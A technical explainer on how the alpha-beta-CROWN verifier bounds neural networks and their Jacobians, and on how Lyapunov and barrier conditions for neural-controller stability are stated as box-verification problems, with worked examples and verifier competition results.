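# Bounding neural-network Jacobians to verify closed-loop stability with alpha-beta-CROWN

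## What a bound-propagation verifier computes

A neural network controller is a trained function that takes the state of a physical system (for a pendulum, its angle and speed) and returns the force to apply. Such controllers often work well in simulation, but this does not guarantee stability, which means that the system will settle where it should from every starting state. Proving stability requires showing that an inequality holds at every state in some region. For continuous-time systems, the inequality contains a derivative, often of a function that is itself a neural network. alpha-beta-CROWN is a program for proving such inequalities.

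The program answers one question, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write as

$$F(x) > 0 \quad \text{for all } x \in B.$$

Here $F$ returns a single number and $B$ is a box, meaning each input variable ranges independently over its own interval. A region of any other shape has to be encoded in $F$, which will be necessary for stability conditions.

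Evaluating $F$ at sample points can refute the claim but cannot prove it. With six variables, a grid with 100 values per variable already has a trillion points, and $F$ may still be negative between them. Ruling that out requires a limit on how fast $F$ changes between neighbouring points, and that limit must itself hold throughout the box. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a directed search, has the same weakness. It starts from a batch of points, follows the gradient of $F$ downhill and moves any point that leaves the box back inside. It finds many violations quickly, but finding none does not prove that none exist. The developers of alpha-beta-CROWN built a set of test problems around this gap, SoundnessBench, which appears in the report on an annual contest between verifiers, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues,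 2025). Every problem has a counterexample, and some counterexamples are deliberately placed where PGD has trouble finding them, so a verifier that claims to have proved one of these problems most likely has a bug.

Exact methods become impractical even on small networks. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that finding the smallest input change that flips a ReLU network's decision is NP-complete, and that Reluplex, an exact solver, can take several hours on a network of 300 neurons. Their algorithm, CROWN, computes a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum of $F$ over the box instead of the exact minimum. If the bound is positive, $F$ is positive everywhere on the box. Computing the bound for a network of over 10,000 neurons takes about a minute on one processor core.

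### Enclosing each operation between two lines

The verifier needs $F$ as a computation graph, which is a network of elementary operations that feed into one another without loops. For example, the graph for $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)+3$ multiplies $x$ by 2, subtracts 1, applies ReLU and adds 3. (ReLU, a common activation function in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.) Graphs in control are larger. One graph may contain the controller, the equations of motion, a function that certifies stability, and nodes that compute derivatives.

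Each operation $h$ then gets a linear relaxation, a pair of linear functions that enclose it over the range $Z$ of inputs it can receive:

$$A_\ell z + b_\ell \;\le\; h(z) \;\le\; A_u z + b_u \quad \text{for all } z \in Z.$$

For additions and multiplications by a constant the two sides coincide and nothing is lost. For a nonlinear operation the fit depends on $Z$, so the verifier first needs guaranteed limits on what goes in, the pre-activation bounds $\ell$ and $u$. If a ReLU's input $y$ can only be positive, the ReLU is simply $y$; if it can only be negative, the ReLU is 0. Only when $\ell < 0 < u$ is there a gap:

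$$\alpha y \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-\ell}\,(y-\ell), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and no other line fits as tightly from above. The lower line passes through the origin and is a valid bound for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The area between it and the ReLU is $\alpha\ell^2/2 + (1-\alpha)u^2/2$, which is linear in $\alpha$, so either $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$ minimizes it. Zhang and colleagues therefore use slope 1 when $u \ge |\ell|$ and slope 0 otherwise. On large ReLU image classifiers, this rule let them certify input changes 19 to 26 percent larger than those certified by Fast-Lin, an earlier method that forced the lower line to be parallel to the upper one.

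The verifier bounds smooth functions such as tanh and sine in the same way, but with different lines. If the curve bends only one way over the interval, a chord bounds it on one side and a tangent on the other. If the bend changes direction, tangents can bound it on both sides. The verifier can also relax products of two varying quantities, though this involves more choices.

The relaxations need bounds on intermediate values, so the verifier first bounds each intermediate node as if it were the output. This recursion stops at the inputs, whose bounds are the box itself. Li and colleagues call this the simplest and tightest option. Another method can supply the intermediate bounds with less computation, but those bounds are looser.

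### The backward pass

Suppose the last step of the network is $F = c^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ with $y = Wz$, where $z$ is the output of the layer before. (Biases only add constants.) To get a lower bound, CROWN starts at $F$ and works back towards $x$:

1. Look at the sign of each coefficient in $c$. A positive coefficient takes the lower line of its ReLU. A negative one takes the upper line, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number turns it round.
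2. Replace every ReLU by the chosen line. Write $c^+$ and $c^-$ for the positive and negative parts of $c$, $D_\ell$ and $D_u$ for the diagonal matrices of lower and upper slopes, and $b_\ell$ and $b_u$ for the intercepts. Then
$$F \;\ge\; \left(c^{+\top} D_\ell + c^{-\top} D_u\right) y \;+\; c^{+\top} b_\ell + c^{-\top} b_u.$$
3. Substitute $y = Wz$. This step is exact, and it leaves a linear function of $z$ with new coefficients.
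4. Go back to step 1 with those coefficients and the ReLUs of the previous layer, until only $x$ remains: $F(x) \ge a^\top x + b$ on the whole box.
5. Minimise that linear function. With $[\ell_i, u_i]$ now standing for the interval of the $i$-th input, the minimum is
$$\sum_i \left(a_i^+ \ell_i + a_i^- u_i\right) + b.$$

The last step sets each variable to the lower end of its interval if its coefficient is positive and to the upper end if it is negative, so no optimiser is needed. The same procedure with the two lines exchanged gives an upper bound on $F$.

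The 2018 version of CROWN handled networks arranged in layers. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) extended it to arbitrary computation graphs and released the result as auto_LiRPA, the library that computes the bounds inside alpha-beta-CROWN. In a general graph, one node may feed several others, and it receives a coefficient back from each. The algorithm adds these coefficients and processes the node only once all of them have arrived. Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting linear bounds hold over the entire input region if each local relaxation is valid.

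One such pass takes about as much compute as an ordinary gradient computation. Computing the intermediate bounds is the slow part. For a network of $m$ layers with $n$ neurons each, Zhang and colleagues put the total time at $O(m^2 n^3)$, where one of the two factors of $m$ comes from bounding all the earlier layers first.

### A worked example, and what intervals lose

Take $F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)+3$ for $x$ between 0 and 2. The ReLU's input $y = 2x-1$ runs from $-1$ to 3, so its lower line is $\alpha y$ and its upper line is $\tfrac34(y+1)$. The ReLU enters $F$ with coefficient $+1$, which selects the lower line:

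$$F(x) \;\ge\; \alpha(2x-1)+3 \;=\; 2\alpha x + 3 - \alpha.$$

The coefficient of $x$ is never negative, so the minimum is at $x=0$ and equals $3-\alpha$. A slope of $\alpha=0$ gives 3, the true minimum of $F$, while the area rule sets $\alpha=1$ (since 3 exceeds 1) and gives 2. Both are valid lower bounds, but only the first would prove, for example, that $F$ stays above 2.5.

Interval arithmetic is a simpler alternative that pushes a range forward through the graph: $2x$ lies in $[0,4]$, $2x-1$ in $[-1,3]$, the ReLU in $[0,3]$ and $F$ in $[3,6]$. For this function, the result is exact and takes less computation. But the bounds can be loose when $x$ occurs twice. Let $G(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)+3-2x$ on the same interval. From $x = \tfrac12$ upwards, the two copies of $2x$ cancel and $G$ is constantly 2, so its full range is $[2,3]$. Interval arithmetic subtracts $[0,4]$ from $[3,6]$ and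 gets $[-1,6]$. The lower bound of $-1$ combines the smallest value of the first part, which occurs for $x$ up to $\tfrac12$, with the largest value of $2x$, which occurs only at $x=2$, because a range doesn't record which input produced each value. The backward pass collects all the coefficients on $x$ before minimising. With slope 1, it gets a lower bound of $(2x-1)+3-2x = 2$, which is exact.

The two functions contain the same ReLU with the same pre-activation bounds, yet the best slope is 0 for $F$ and 1 for $G$. A rule that uses only $\ell$ and $u$ therefore can't choose the best slope for both. alpha-CROWN instead treats each slope $\alpha$ as a free parameter and tunes it by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Any slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so if the tuning stops early, the bound may be looser but is still sound.

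The advantage of linear bounds over interval arithmetic varies widely across real networks. Xu and colleagues trained a Transformer to classify the sentiment of sentences, with no special effort to make it verifiable. They then measured how many test sentences would provably keep the same classification if any one word were replaced by a synonym. Interval arithmetic certified 0.6 percent of the sentences, and the backward pass, using intermediate bounds from a linear method that needs less computation, certified 65.0 percent. On an LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, neither method certified more than 1 percent.

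### Splitting the box

Linear bounds can fail even with the best slopes. Consider

$$K(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \tfrac14, \qquad 0 \le x \le 2.$$

Its minimum is $\tfrac14$, so $K > 0$. The verifier replaces the first ReLU with its lower line, $\alpha(2x-1)$. The second ReLU has a negative coefficient, so the verifier replaces it with its upper line, $x/2$. Substituting both lines gives $(2\alpha-1)x - \alpha + \tfrac14$, and the best choice, $\alpha = \tfrac12$, yields a lower bound of $-\tfrac14$.

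Cutting the interval at $x=1$ removes the difficulty. On the left half the second ReLU is always 0, and slope 0 for the first gives the bound $\tfrac14$. On the right half both ReLUs are active, so no relaxation is needed and $K$ is exactly $1\tfrac14$. Branch and bound makes such cuts systematically. The verifier repeatedly takes a batch of boxes from a stack, bounds $F$ on each, discards those with a positive lower bound, cuts the others in two and puts the halves back. If the stack empties, the property holds on the original box. Smaller boxes give narrower pre-activation bounds, which tighten the relaxations and leave more ReLUs with inputs on one side of zero. The method is practical largely because a GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

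Which side to cut matters. Li and colleagues often prefer the side with the largest $|a_i|(u_i-\ell_i)$, along which the linear bound changes most across the box, over the obvious choice of the longest side. They do not claim that this always helps.

beta-CROWN allows a different kind of cut, on a neuron instead of an input: the verifier assumes that a ReLU's input is positive in one branch and negative in the other, and works this assumption into the bound through multipliers, the betas. That is useful for image classifiers with thousands of inputs. When the cut is on the input box, the smaller box already carries the constraint.

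Comparing alpha-beta-CROWN with SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool in the 2026 contest, gives a rough idea of how much branching helps. SuperSimple runs PGD, then CROWN and alpha-CROWN from auto_LiRPA, but doesn't branch. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that in the regular track SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and proved 544 properties, while alpha-beta-CROWN found 1,182 and proved 1,982. Not all of the gap in proofs is due to branching, since alpha-beta-CROWN also uses cutting planes and, on small networks, integer programming, and SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU.

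### "Not proved" is not "false"

$F$ can stay at or above zero even when its lower bound is negative, as the bound of $-\tfrac14$ for $K$ shows, because the bound comes from a linear function lying under $F$. The verifier therefore has three answers. "Verified" means that every box left the stack with a positive lower bound. "Falsified" means that the search found a concrete $x$ in the box at which the property fails. "Unknown" means that time ran out first, which leaves open whether the property is true.

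The verifier usually runs PGD first, because a counterexample immediately disproves the property. It then makes a single backward pass over the whole box, followed by branch and bound, with further searches for counterexamples inside the smaller boxes. Unknown results are common enough to plan for. One benchmark in the 2026 contest came from a run of alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of image classifiers trained to be certifiable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, 2,994 remained undecided.

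A "falsified" result is easier to check than a "verified" one, because anyone can evaluate $F$ at the $x$ it provides. A "verified" result has no such witness, so trusting it means trusting the soundness theorem and the code. The theorem concerns real numbers, while the code and the network both use floating-point arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs for "verified" results as a longer-term goal of the contest.

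### Standing among verifiers

alpha-beta-CROWN won the contest in both 2025 and 2026. Scoring gives at most 100 points per benchmark and takes off heavily for wrong answers (150 points for an incorrect result, against 10 for a correct one, before scaling). In 2025 it scored 1566.9 of a possible 1600 in the regular track, ahead of NeuralSAT at 1430.2. Under a second count, in which Kaulen and colleagues allowed a small numerical tolerance in counterexamples, the figures were 1600.0 and 1360.1.

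The margin was thinner in 2026, when alpha-beta-CROWN scored 2344.0 against Vibecheck's 2278.6 in the regular track, and 600.0 against 574.0 in the extended track of less widely supported benchmarks. Of the 3,373 regular instances, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164 and Vibecheck solved 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak produced Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It also combines bound propagation, slope optimisation and branch and bound on a GPU. alpha-beta-CROWN may therefore lose its lead, but the approach looks secure, since both contest reports attribute the best results to linear bound propagation with branch and bound on GPUs. The 2026 report also lists one incorrect result or missing counterexample for alpha-beta-CROWN.

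The ranking is only indirect evidence of how well a verifier handles stability proofs. Most of the scored benchmarks concern the outputs of image classifiers and similar networks. A handful come from control, including one on the stability of neural controllers, with six input variables and a 275-parameter network.

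## Stating closed-loop stability as a condition to verify

Stability concerns where trajectories end up, but the verifier can only check whether inequalities hold at every point of a box. Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 argument connects the two by replacing the trajectories with a single function of the state. The difficulty is stating his conditions over a box without making them too strong to be true.

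### The closed loop and its equilibrium

A continuous-time system follows $\dot x = g(x,u)$, where $x$ is the state, $\dot x$ its rate of change and $u$ the control input, such as a force. Substituting the controller's output $u(x)$ for $u$ gives the closed-loop dynamics

$$\dot x = g(x,u(x)) = f(x),$$

so if the controller is a neural network, $f$ contains that network. In discrete time the same substitution gives $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$, where $f$ returns the next state instead of a velocity.

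An equilibrium $x^*$ is a state in which the system stays put, so $f(x^*) = 0$ in continuous time and $f(x^*) = x^*$ in discrete time. At $x^*$ the controller must output the input $u^*$ that keeps the system there. This input isn't always zero; a hovering drone, for example, needs thrust equal to its weight.

The region of attraction of $x^*$ is the set of starting states from which the system converges to $x^*$. For the one-variable system $\dot x = x^3 - x$, which has equilibria at $-1$, 0 and 1, the region of attraction of 0 is the open interval from $-1$ to 1. A trajectory that starts above 1 diverges to infinity. With a neural controller, the region usually has no formula, so the aim is to prove that some set, preferably a large one, lies inside it.

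### Lyapunov's argument

A pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still. A Lyapunov function $V$ plays the role of the energy for systems that may have no physical energy to speak of. Wang and Fazlyab (2024), in *Actor-Critic Physics-Informed Neural Lyapunov Control*, state the continuous-time theorem for a differentiable $V$ on a region $D$ around the equilibrium:

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and }\ \dot V(x) < 0 \quad \text{for all other } x \in D.$$

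If these conditions hold, trajectories that start close enough to $x^*$ stay close and converge to it. By the chain rule, the rate of change of $V$ along a trajectory is

$$\dot V(x) = \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x),$$

which depends only on the current state. Nobody has to solve the equation of motion.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that all of $D$ is in the region of attraction, because a trajectory can leave $D$ while $V$ is still falling, and the theorem's conditions may not hold outside $D$. A bounded sublevel set $\{V \le c\}$ that fits inside $D$ is forward invariant, because a trajectory could leave it only if $V$ rose. Every trajectory that starts in such a set converges to the equilibrium. For $\dot x = x^3 - x$ and $V = x^2$, $\dot V = -2x^2(1-x^2)$, which is negative whenever $0 < |x| < 1$. Every sublevel set with $c < 1$ is therefore in the region of attraction.

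### Two successive states, or a derivative

In discrete time, the decrease condition compares $V$ at two successive states:

$$V(f(x)) - V(x) \le -\kappa V(x), \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

Each step multiplies $V$ by at most $1-\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, $V$ is below one percent of its starting value after 44 steps. The computation graph contains $V$ twice and no derivative, so $V$ may have kinks. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, take advantage of this with

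$$V(x) = |\phi(x) - \phi(x^*)| + \lVert(\varepsilon I + R^\top R)(x - x^*)\rVert_1,$$

where $\phi$ is a neural network, $R$ a trained matrix and $\varepsilon$ a small positive number. Both terms vanish at $x^*$, the first is never negative, and the second is positive everywhere else. The first two Lyapunov conditions hold by construction, which leaves only the decrease to verify.

The continuous-time counterpart is

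$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x) \le -\kappa V(x), \qquad \kappa > 0,$$

under which $V$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-\kappa t}$. Now the graph has to contain the gradient of $V$ and multiply each of its components by a component of $f$. Linear relaxations are poor at bounding products, so this makes verification much harder.

$V$ must also be differentiable, which rules out the construction above because it has a kink at $x^*$. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) instead passes the output of a network through a sigmoid, which keeps $V$ smooth and between 0 and 1. But a sigmoid never reaches 0, so training can only make $V(x^*) = 0$ hold approximately.

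### From a sublevel set to a box

The decrease has to hold on a sublevel set, whose shape depends on $V$, but the verifier accepts only boxes. According to Yang and colleagues, earlier work on neural controllers handled this by proving the decrease on the whole box $B$ and then certifying the largest sublevel set that fits inside $B$.

The first step is stricter than necessary. For $\dot x = x^3 - x$ on the box $[-2,2]$, $\dot V$ is positive wherever $|x| > 1$, so the proof fails even though $V$ is a valid certificate on $\{V \le 0.9\}$. It's easy to choose a smaller box with one variable, but in higher dimensions a box large enough to be useful tends to have corners well outside the region of attraction. When Yang and colleagues trained a controller for a planar quadrotor (six state variables) under the two-step condition, PGD could always find counterexamples. They succeeded once they required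 $V$ to decrease only inside the sublevel set.

The second step also leaves out part of the region. Yang and colleagues give the example of $x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t$ on the square $[-1,1]^2$, with $V$ the squared distance from the origin. Every trajectory that starts in the square stays there and converges to the origin, but the largest sublevel set of $V$ inside the square is the unit disc, which covers 79 percent of the square's area.

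Their remedy is to make membership of the sublevel set part of the condition. They want to show that if a state in $B$ has $V(x) < \rho$, then $V$ decreases and the next state is still in $B$. "If P then Q" is equivalent to "not P, or Q", so this becomes

$$\bigl(V(f(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \ \text{ and }\ f(x) \in B\bigr) \ \text{ or }\ V(x) \ge \rho \qquad \text{for all } x \in B.$$

The certified set is the part of $\{V < \rho\}$ inside the box. A trajectory that starts in this set stays in it, and $V$ decreases at every step.

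For a condition joined by "or", the verifier bounds all the alternatives together and discards a sub-box once any one of them holds throughout it. It can't use one alternative for the left half of a sub-box and another for the right half without splitting the sub-box first. Verification is therefore easier if the decrease also holds slightly beyond the level $\rho$, because sub-boxes that straddle the surface $V = \rho$ can then satisfy the condition through the decrease alone.

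### Why the neighbourhood of the equilibrium is left out

In continuous time, the decrease condition fails near $x^*$ for almost any learned $V$. At $x^*$ itself $f$ is zero, so $\dot V = 0$. But the condition demands $\dot V \le -\kappa V(x^*)$, which is negative if $V(x^*)$ is even slightly positive. (Both the 2025 paper and the 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues print the Lyapunov theorem with a strict inequality at every state, including $x^*$, where not even a perfect $V$ satisfies it. Wang and Fazlyab's version correctly leaves that point out.)

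The trouble usually spreads beyond the single point. Suppose that the minimum of $V$ lies slightly to one side of $x^*$, so that $\nabla V(x^*)$ isn't zero. Close to $x^*$ the dynamics are roughly linear, $f(x) \approx A(x - x^*)$, and therefore

$$\dot V(x) \approx \nabla V(x^*)\cdot A(x - x^*).$$

This changes sign when $x$ moves to the opposite side of $x^*$. Unless the linear term is zero, about half of the states very close to $x^*$ violate the condition. These are real counterexamples, so tighter bounds wouldn't remove them.

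Even with an exact $V$, the margin by which the condition holds shrinks to zero at $x^*$, so the bounds must get tighter near it. The same problem arises in discrete time, where Yang and colleagues changed the verifier's splitting rule to favour cuts at $x^*$.

Wang and Fazlyab exclude a small ball around the origin "to avoid numerical errors", but a trajectory that enters such a ball may leave it again. Li and colleagues' 2025 paper instead excludes a small sublevel set $\{V \le c_1\}$, with $c_1$ just above $V(x^*)$. If $V$ decreases everywhere along the boundary of that set, a trajectory that enters it can't leave.

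### The two-level criterion

The criterion uses two levels, $0 < c_1 < c_2$, and has two parts:

1. At every state in the box with $c_1 \le V(x) \le c_2$, $V$ decreases.
2. At every state on a face of the box with $V(x) \le c_2$, the flow doesn't point out of the box.

In the form that Li and colleagues give in the 2026 tutorial, the first part becomes a disjunction over the whole box:

$$\dot V(x) \le -\kappa V(x) \ \text{ or }\ V(x) > c_2 \ \text{ or }\ V(x) < c_1 \qquad \text{for all } x \in B.$$

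There is no separate check that $V$ is positive, because $V$ is at least $c_1$ wherever the first alternative is needed.

For the second part, they multiply $f$ by the outward normal of the face. The normal of a box face points along one coordinate axis, so the product is just one component of $f$, up to sign. On the face where $x_i$ takes its largest value, the condition is

$$f_i(x) \le 0 \ \text{ or }\ V(x) > c_2,$$

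and on the opposite face it is the same with $f_i(x) \ge 0$. A system with $n$ state variables has $2n$ faces. Each face is itself a box with one interval shrunk to a single value, so the verifier can take it directly, and this part contains no derivative of $V$. Checking faces is enough in continuous time because a trajectory has to cross the boundary to get out. A discrete-time system can jump over it, which is why the earlier condition checks the next state instead.

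The system $\dot x = x^3 - x$ illustrates the three alternatives, with $V = x^2$, $\kappa = 0.1$, $c_1 = 0.01$, $c_2 = 0.9$ and the box $[-2,2]$. The first alternative holds when $x^2 \le 0.95$, the second when $x^2 > 0.9$ and the third when $x^2 < 0.01$, so every state satisfies at least one. The face condition holds trivially because $V = 4$ on the two faces, $x = \pm 2$. The proof covers all starting states up to $|x| = 0.948$, and the true limit is 1.

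The faces matter when the sublevel set sticks out of the box. The double integrator, a standard test system, is a mass on a line with position $x_1$, velocity $x_2$ and a force $u$, so that $\dot x_1 = x_2$ and $\dot x_2 = u$. With the controller $u = -x_1 - x_2$ and

$$V = \tfrac32 x_1^2 + x_1x_2 + x_2^2,$$

the derivative works out to $\dot V = -x_1^2 - x_2^2$, which is negative everywhere except at the origin. Let the box be $[-1,1]^2$. On the right face, $x_1 = 1$, the outward flow is $x_2$, so the mass leaves the box there if it is still moving right. At those states $V = \tfrac32 + x_2 + x_2^2$, which is more than $\tfrac32$. On the top face, $x_2 = 1$, the outward flow is $-x_1 - 1$, which is never positive. The other two faces are mirror images. Any $c_2$ up to $\tfrac32$ therefore satisfies the face condition, whereas the largest sublevel set that fits entirely inside the box has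 level $\tfrac56$.

### What the criterion proves

Consider a trajectory that starts in the box with $V \le c_2$. To leave this set, it has to cross either a face of the box or the surface $V = c_2$. It can't cross the face, where the flow points inward or along it, and it can't cross the surface, where $V$ is decreasing. (Allowing flow along the face requires $f$ to be Lipschitz, meaning that it changes at a limited rate, which holds for the usual controllers and dynamics on a bounded box.) As long as the trajectory is in the band between the levels, $V$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\kappa t}$, so it reaches $c_1$ within

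$$t = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{c_2}{c_1}.$$

For the example with $x^3 - x$, that is 45 units of time. After that, the trajectory stays in the smaller set, by the same argument at level $c_1$.

Requiring $\dot V \le -\kappa V$ ensures that $V$ reaches $c_1$. The 2025 paper states the criterion without $\kappa$, requiring only $\dot V < 0$ where $c_1 < V \le c_2$. Its proof infers that $V$ must eventually reach $c_1$ because it keeps decreasing, but a decreasing quantity can level off. The system $\dot x = 1 - x$ with $V = x^2$, $c_1 = 1$, $c_2 = 4$ and the box $[-2,2]$ meets the paper's conditions, yet a trajectory from $x = 2$ approaches 1 forever without reaching it. Requiring $\dot V < 0$ at $V = c_1$ as well would also suffice, because continuity then keeps $\dot V$ below some fixed negative number throughout the band.

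The result applies only inside the box. Both papers state the theorem as if it covered the full sublevel sets, but the proof in the 2025 paper uses their intersection with the box, and a learned $V$ may well fall below $c_2$ outside it.

The criterion doesn't prove convergence to $x^*$, because the system may settle at a different point inside $\{V \le c_1\}$ or circle there indefinitely. Li and colleagues say in the tutorial that, because $\{V \le c_1\}$ is small in practice, the theorem "essentially proves" that the $c_2$ set lies in the region of attraction. That is reasonable if ending up very close to $x^*$ is good enough, but proving convergence requires a separate argument about the dynamics near $x^*$.

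Because $x^*$ does not appear in the two conditions, we also have to check that the states in $B$ with $V(x) \le c_1$ all lie close to it. If $V$ also fell below $c_1$ in another part of the box, trajectories could end up there and the criterion would still hold. The verifier can rule this out with one more condition, that every state in $B$ either has $V(x) > c_1$ or lies in a chosen small box around $x^*$.

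### Verifying only a thin band

The levels $c_1$ and $c_2$ are free choices, and the verifier can adjust them during a run. Moving them closer together makes the problem easier, because the decrease then has to hold on a smaller set. In the 2025 paper, Li and colleagues set $c_2$ above $c_1$ by an arbitrarily small amount, such as $10^{-5}$ for the planar quadrotor. Together with the face condition, decrease on the thin band between the two levels still proves that the part of $\{V \le c_1\}$ inside the box is forward invariant, since a trajectory would have to cross the band to get out.

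Here $\{V \le c_1\}$ is the large region of interest, whereas before, $c_1$ was kept small to shrink the excluded set. The decrease of $V$ inside the region remains unverified. A system that starts there will stay there, which may be valuable for safety, but it need not approach the equilibrium, so it would be wrong to call this result a verified region of attraction.

### Controllers that miss the equilibrium

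Lyapunov's theorem requires the target to be an equilibrium, and training a controller doesn't guarantee that it is. Li and colleagues report that two earlier continuous-time methods failed to ensure this. They tested the trained controllers that Wang and Fazlyab had released, and none output the equilibrium input at the target. The output at the origin should be 0, but it was $u(0) = 0.3733$ for the double integrator and $-0.0633$ for the Van der Pol oscillator, another two-variable test system. The first error is more than a third of the largest force allowed in that experiment, so a mass at rest on the target would accelerate away from it.

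The other method is *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019) by Chang, Roohi and Gao. According to Li and colleagues, its code uses a controller with no bias term, which forces $u(0) = 0$. That is right for the inverted pendulum, but a vehicle following a curved path has to keep steering even when it is exactly on course. They add that an open issue in the code's public repository describes the same fault. They left out both methods for this reason and compared their results with discrete-time methods.

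A verification run can pass even if the system does not converge to the target, because the check skips a neighbourhood of the target. For example, the system $\dot x = d - x$ with a small $d > 0$ settles at $d$ instead of the target 0. With $V = x^2$, the derivative $\dot V = 2x(d-x)$ is negative for every $x$ outside the interval from 0 to $d$, so the check passes if it skips a ball of radius larger than $d$ around the target. The conclusion of the two-level criterion still holds here, since it only places the system somewhere in the small set around the target.

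The mistake is easy to prevent by building the equilibrium into the controller. Li and colleagues use

$$u(x) = u_{\max}\tanh\!\Bigl(N(x) - N(x^*) + \tanh^{-1}\frac{u^*}{u_{\max}}\Bigr),$$

where $N$ is the network and $u_{\max}$ the limit on the input. At $x = x^*$ the two network terms cancel and the output is exactly $u^*$, whatever the weights. Yang and colleagues do the same in discrete time by clipping $N(x) - N(x^*) + u^*$ to the allowed range.

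### Safety conditions have the same form

The product of a gradient and the dynamics also appears when the goal is to keep a system out of danger instead of bringing it to rest. A barrier function $h$ is a differentiable function that is non-negative exactly on the set of safe states. In the tutorial, Li and colleagues give the condition for a box that contains the safe set as

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x) \ge -\alpha h(x) \ \text{ or }\ h(x) < 0, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

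Inside the safe set, $h$ can fall only at a limited rate. The limit tightens as $h$ approaches 0, and at the boundary $h$ can't fall at all, so a trajectory that starts safe stays safe.

A variant called a control barrier function requires only that some allowed input satisfies the inequality at each safe state, without fixing a controller. If the dynamics are linear in the input and the allowed inputs form a polytope (a region with flat sides), the best input is at a corner. The verifier then only has to compute the maximum over finitely many corners, but the term for each corner still contains $\nabla h$ multiplied by the dynamics.

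## Adding the derivative to the computation graph

Continuous-time stability and safety conditions all contain a gradient, but the computation graph of a neural network $V$ outputs only $V$. The verifier needs a graph that also outputs the gradient. The chain rule builds the derivative from multiplications and additions, each of which can be added to the graph as a node.

Li and colleagues describe the construction in the 2026 tutorial. The software starts at the output node, works backward through the graph and attaches a gradient node to each operation. Each gradient node multiplies the derivative arriving from the output side by the local derivative of its operation. The original and new nodes together form the extended graph. Evaluating this graph at a point gives the Jacobian there, and running CROWN on it gives guaranteed bounds on the Jacobian over a box. The bounding algorithm stays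 the same, but it needs linear relaxations for the new operations.

### The Jacobian recursion

For a network arranged in layers, the added nodes follow a short recursion, which Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, use as the basis of their method. Let $h_0 = x$, and let layer $i$ compute $z_i = W_i h_{i-1} + b_i$ followed by the activation $h_i = \sigma(z_i)$. The last layer, $n$, has no activation. Write $J_i$ for the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to $h_{i-1}$, the input of layer $i$. Then $J_n = W_n$, and

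$$J_i = J_{i+1} D_i W_i \qquad \text{for } i = n-1, \dots, 1,$$

where $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix holding the activation slopes $\sigma'(z_i)$. The last step gives $J_1$, the Jacobian with respect to $x$.

Multiplying by the fixed matrix $W_i$ is exact. The difficulty comes from $D_i$, which changes with $x$ because it depends on the pre-activations $z_i$ in the original graph. Each layer therefore adds two operations that need a relaxation:

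- the slope $\sigma'(z_i)$, whose relaxation requires bounds on $z_i$;
- the product of $J_{i+1}$ and $D_i$, whose relaxation requires bounds on the entries of $J_{i+1}$ as well as on the slopes.

Both halves of the extended graph need intermediate bounds. The verifier first bounds $z_1$ to $z_{n-1}$ in the original half, then $J_{n-1}$ down to $J_2$ in the added half, and finally $J_1$. If the network has a single output, as $V$ does, $J_{i+1}$ has one entry for each neuron in layer $i$, so the number of intermediate quantities to bound roughly doubles.

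With one hidden layer, $J_2 = W_2$ is constant, so the product only multiplies each slope by a fixed number and doesn't loosen the bounds. Both factors vary with $x$ when the network has two or more hidden layers.

### The extended graph of a small function

The function $g(x) = \tanh(x) - 0.5\tanh(2x)$ is a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. Its extended graph is small enough to write out in full. A bar marks a gradient node, so $\bar t$ is the derivative of $g$ with respect to $t$.

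| Half | Node | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $x$ | input |
| Original | $p$ | $2x$ |
| Original | $s$ | $\tanh(x)$ |
| Original | $t$ | $\tanh(p)$ |
| Original | $q$ | $0.5\,t$ |
| Original | $g$ | $s - q$ |
| Added | $\bar g$ | $1$ |
| Added | $\bar s$ | $\bar g = 1$ |
| Added | $\bar q$ | $-\bar g = -1$ |
| Added | $\bar t$ | $0.5\,\bar q = -0.5$ |
| Added | $d_1$ | $\tanh'(x)$ |
| Added | $d_2$ | $\tanh'(p)$ |
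| Added | $\bar p$ | $\bar t\, d_2 = -0.5\tanh'(p)$ |
| Added | $r_1$ | $\bar s\, d_1 = \tanh'(x)$ |
| Added | $r_2$ | $2\bar p = -\tanh'(p)$ |
| Added | $\bar x$ | $r_1 + r_2$ |

The last node is the derivative, $g'(x) = \tanh'(x) - \tanh'(2x)$. It has two terms because $x$ affects $g$ along two paths, one through $s$ and one through $p$.

The recursion gives the same result in matrix form. Here $W_1$ is the column $(1, 2)$, $W_2$ is the row $(1, -0.5)$, and $D_1$ has $\tanh'(x)$ and $\tanh'(2x)$ on its diagonal, so $W_2 D_1 W_1 = \tanh'(x) - \tanh'(2x)$.

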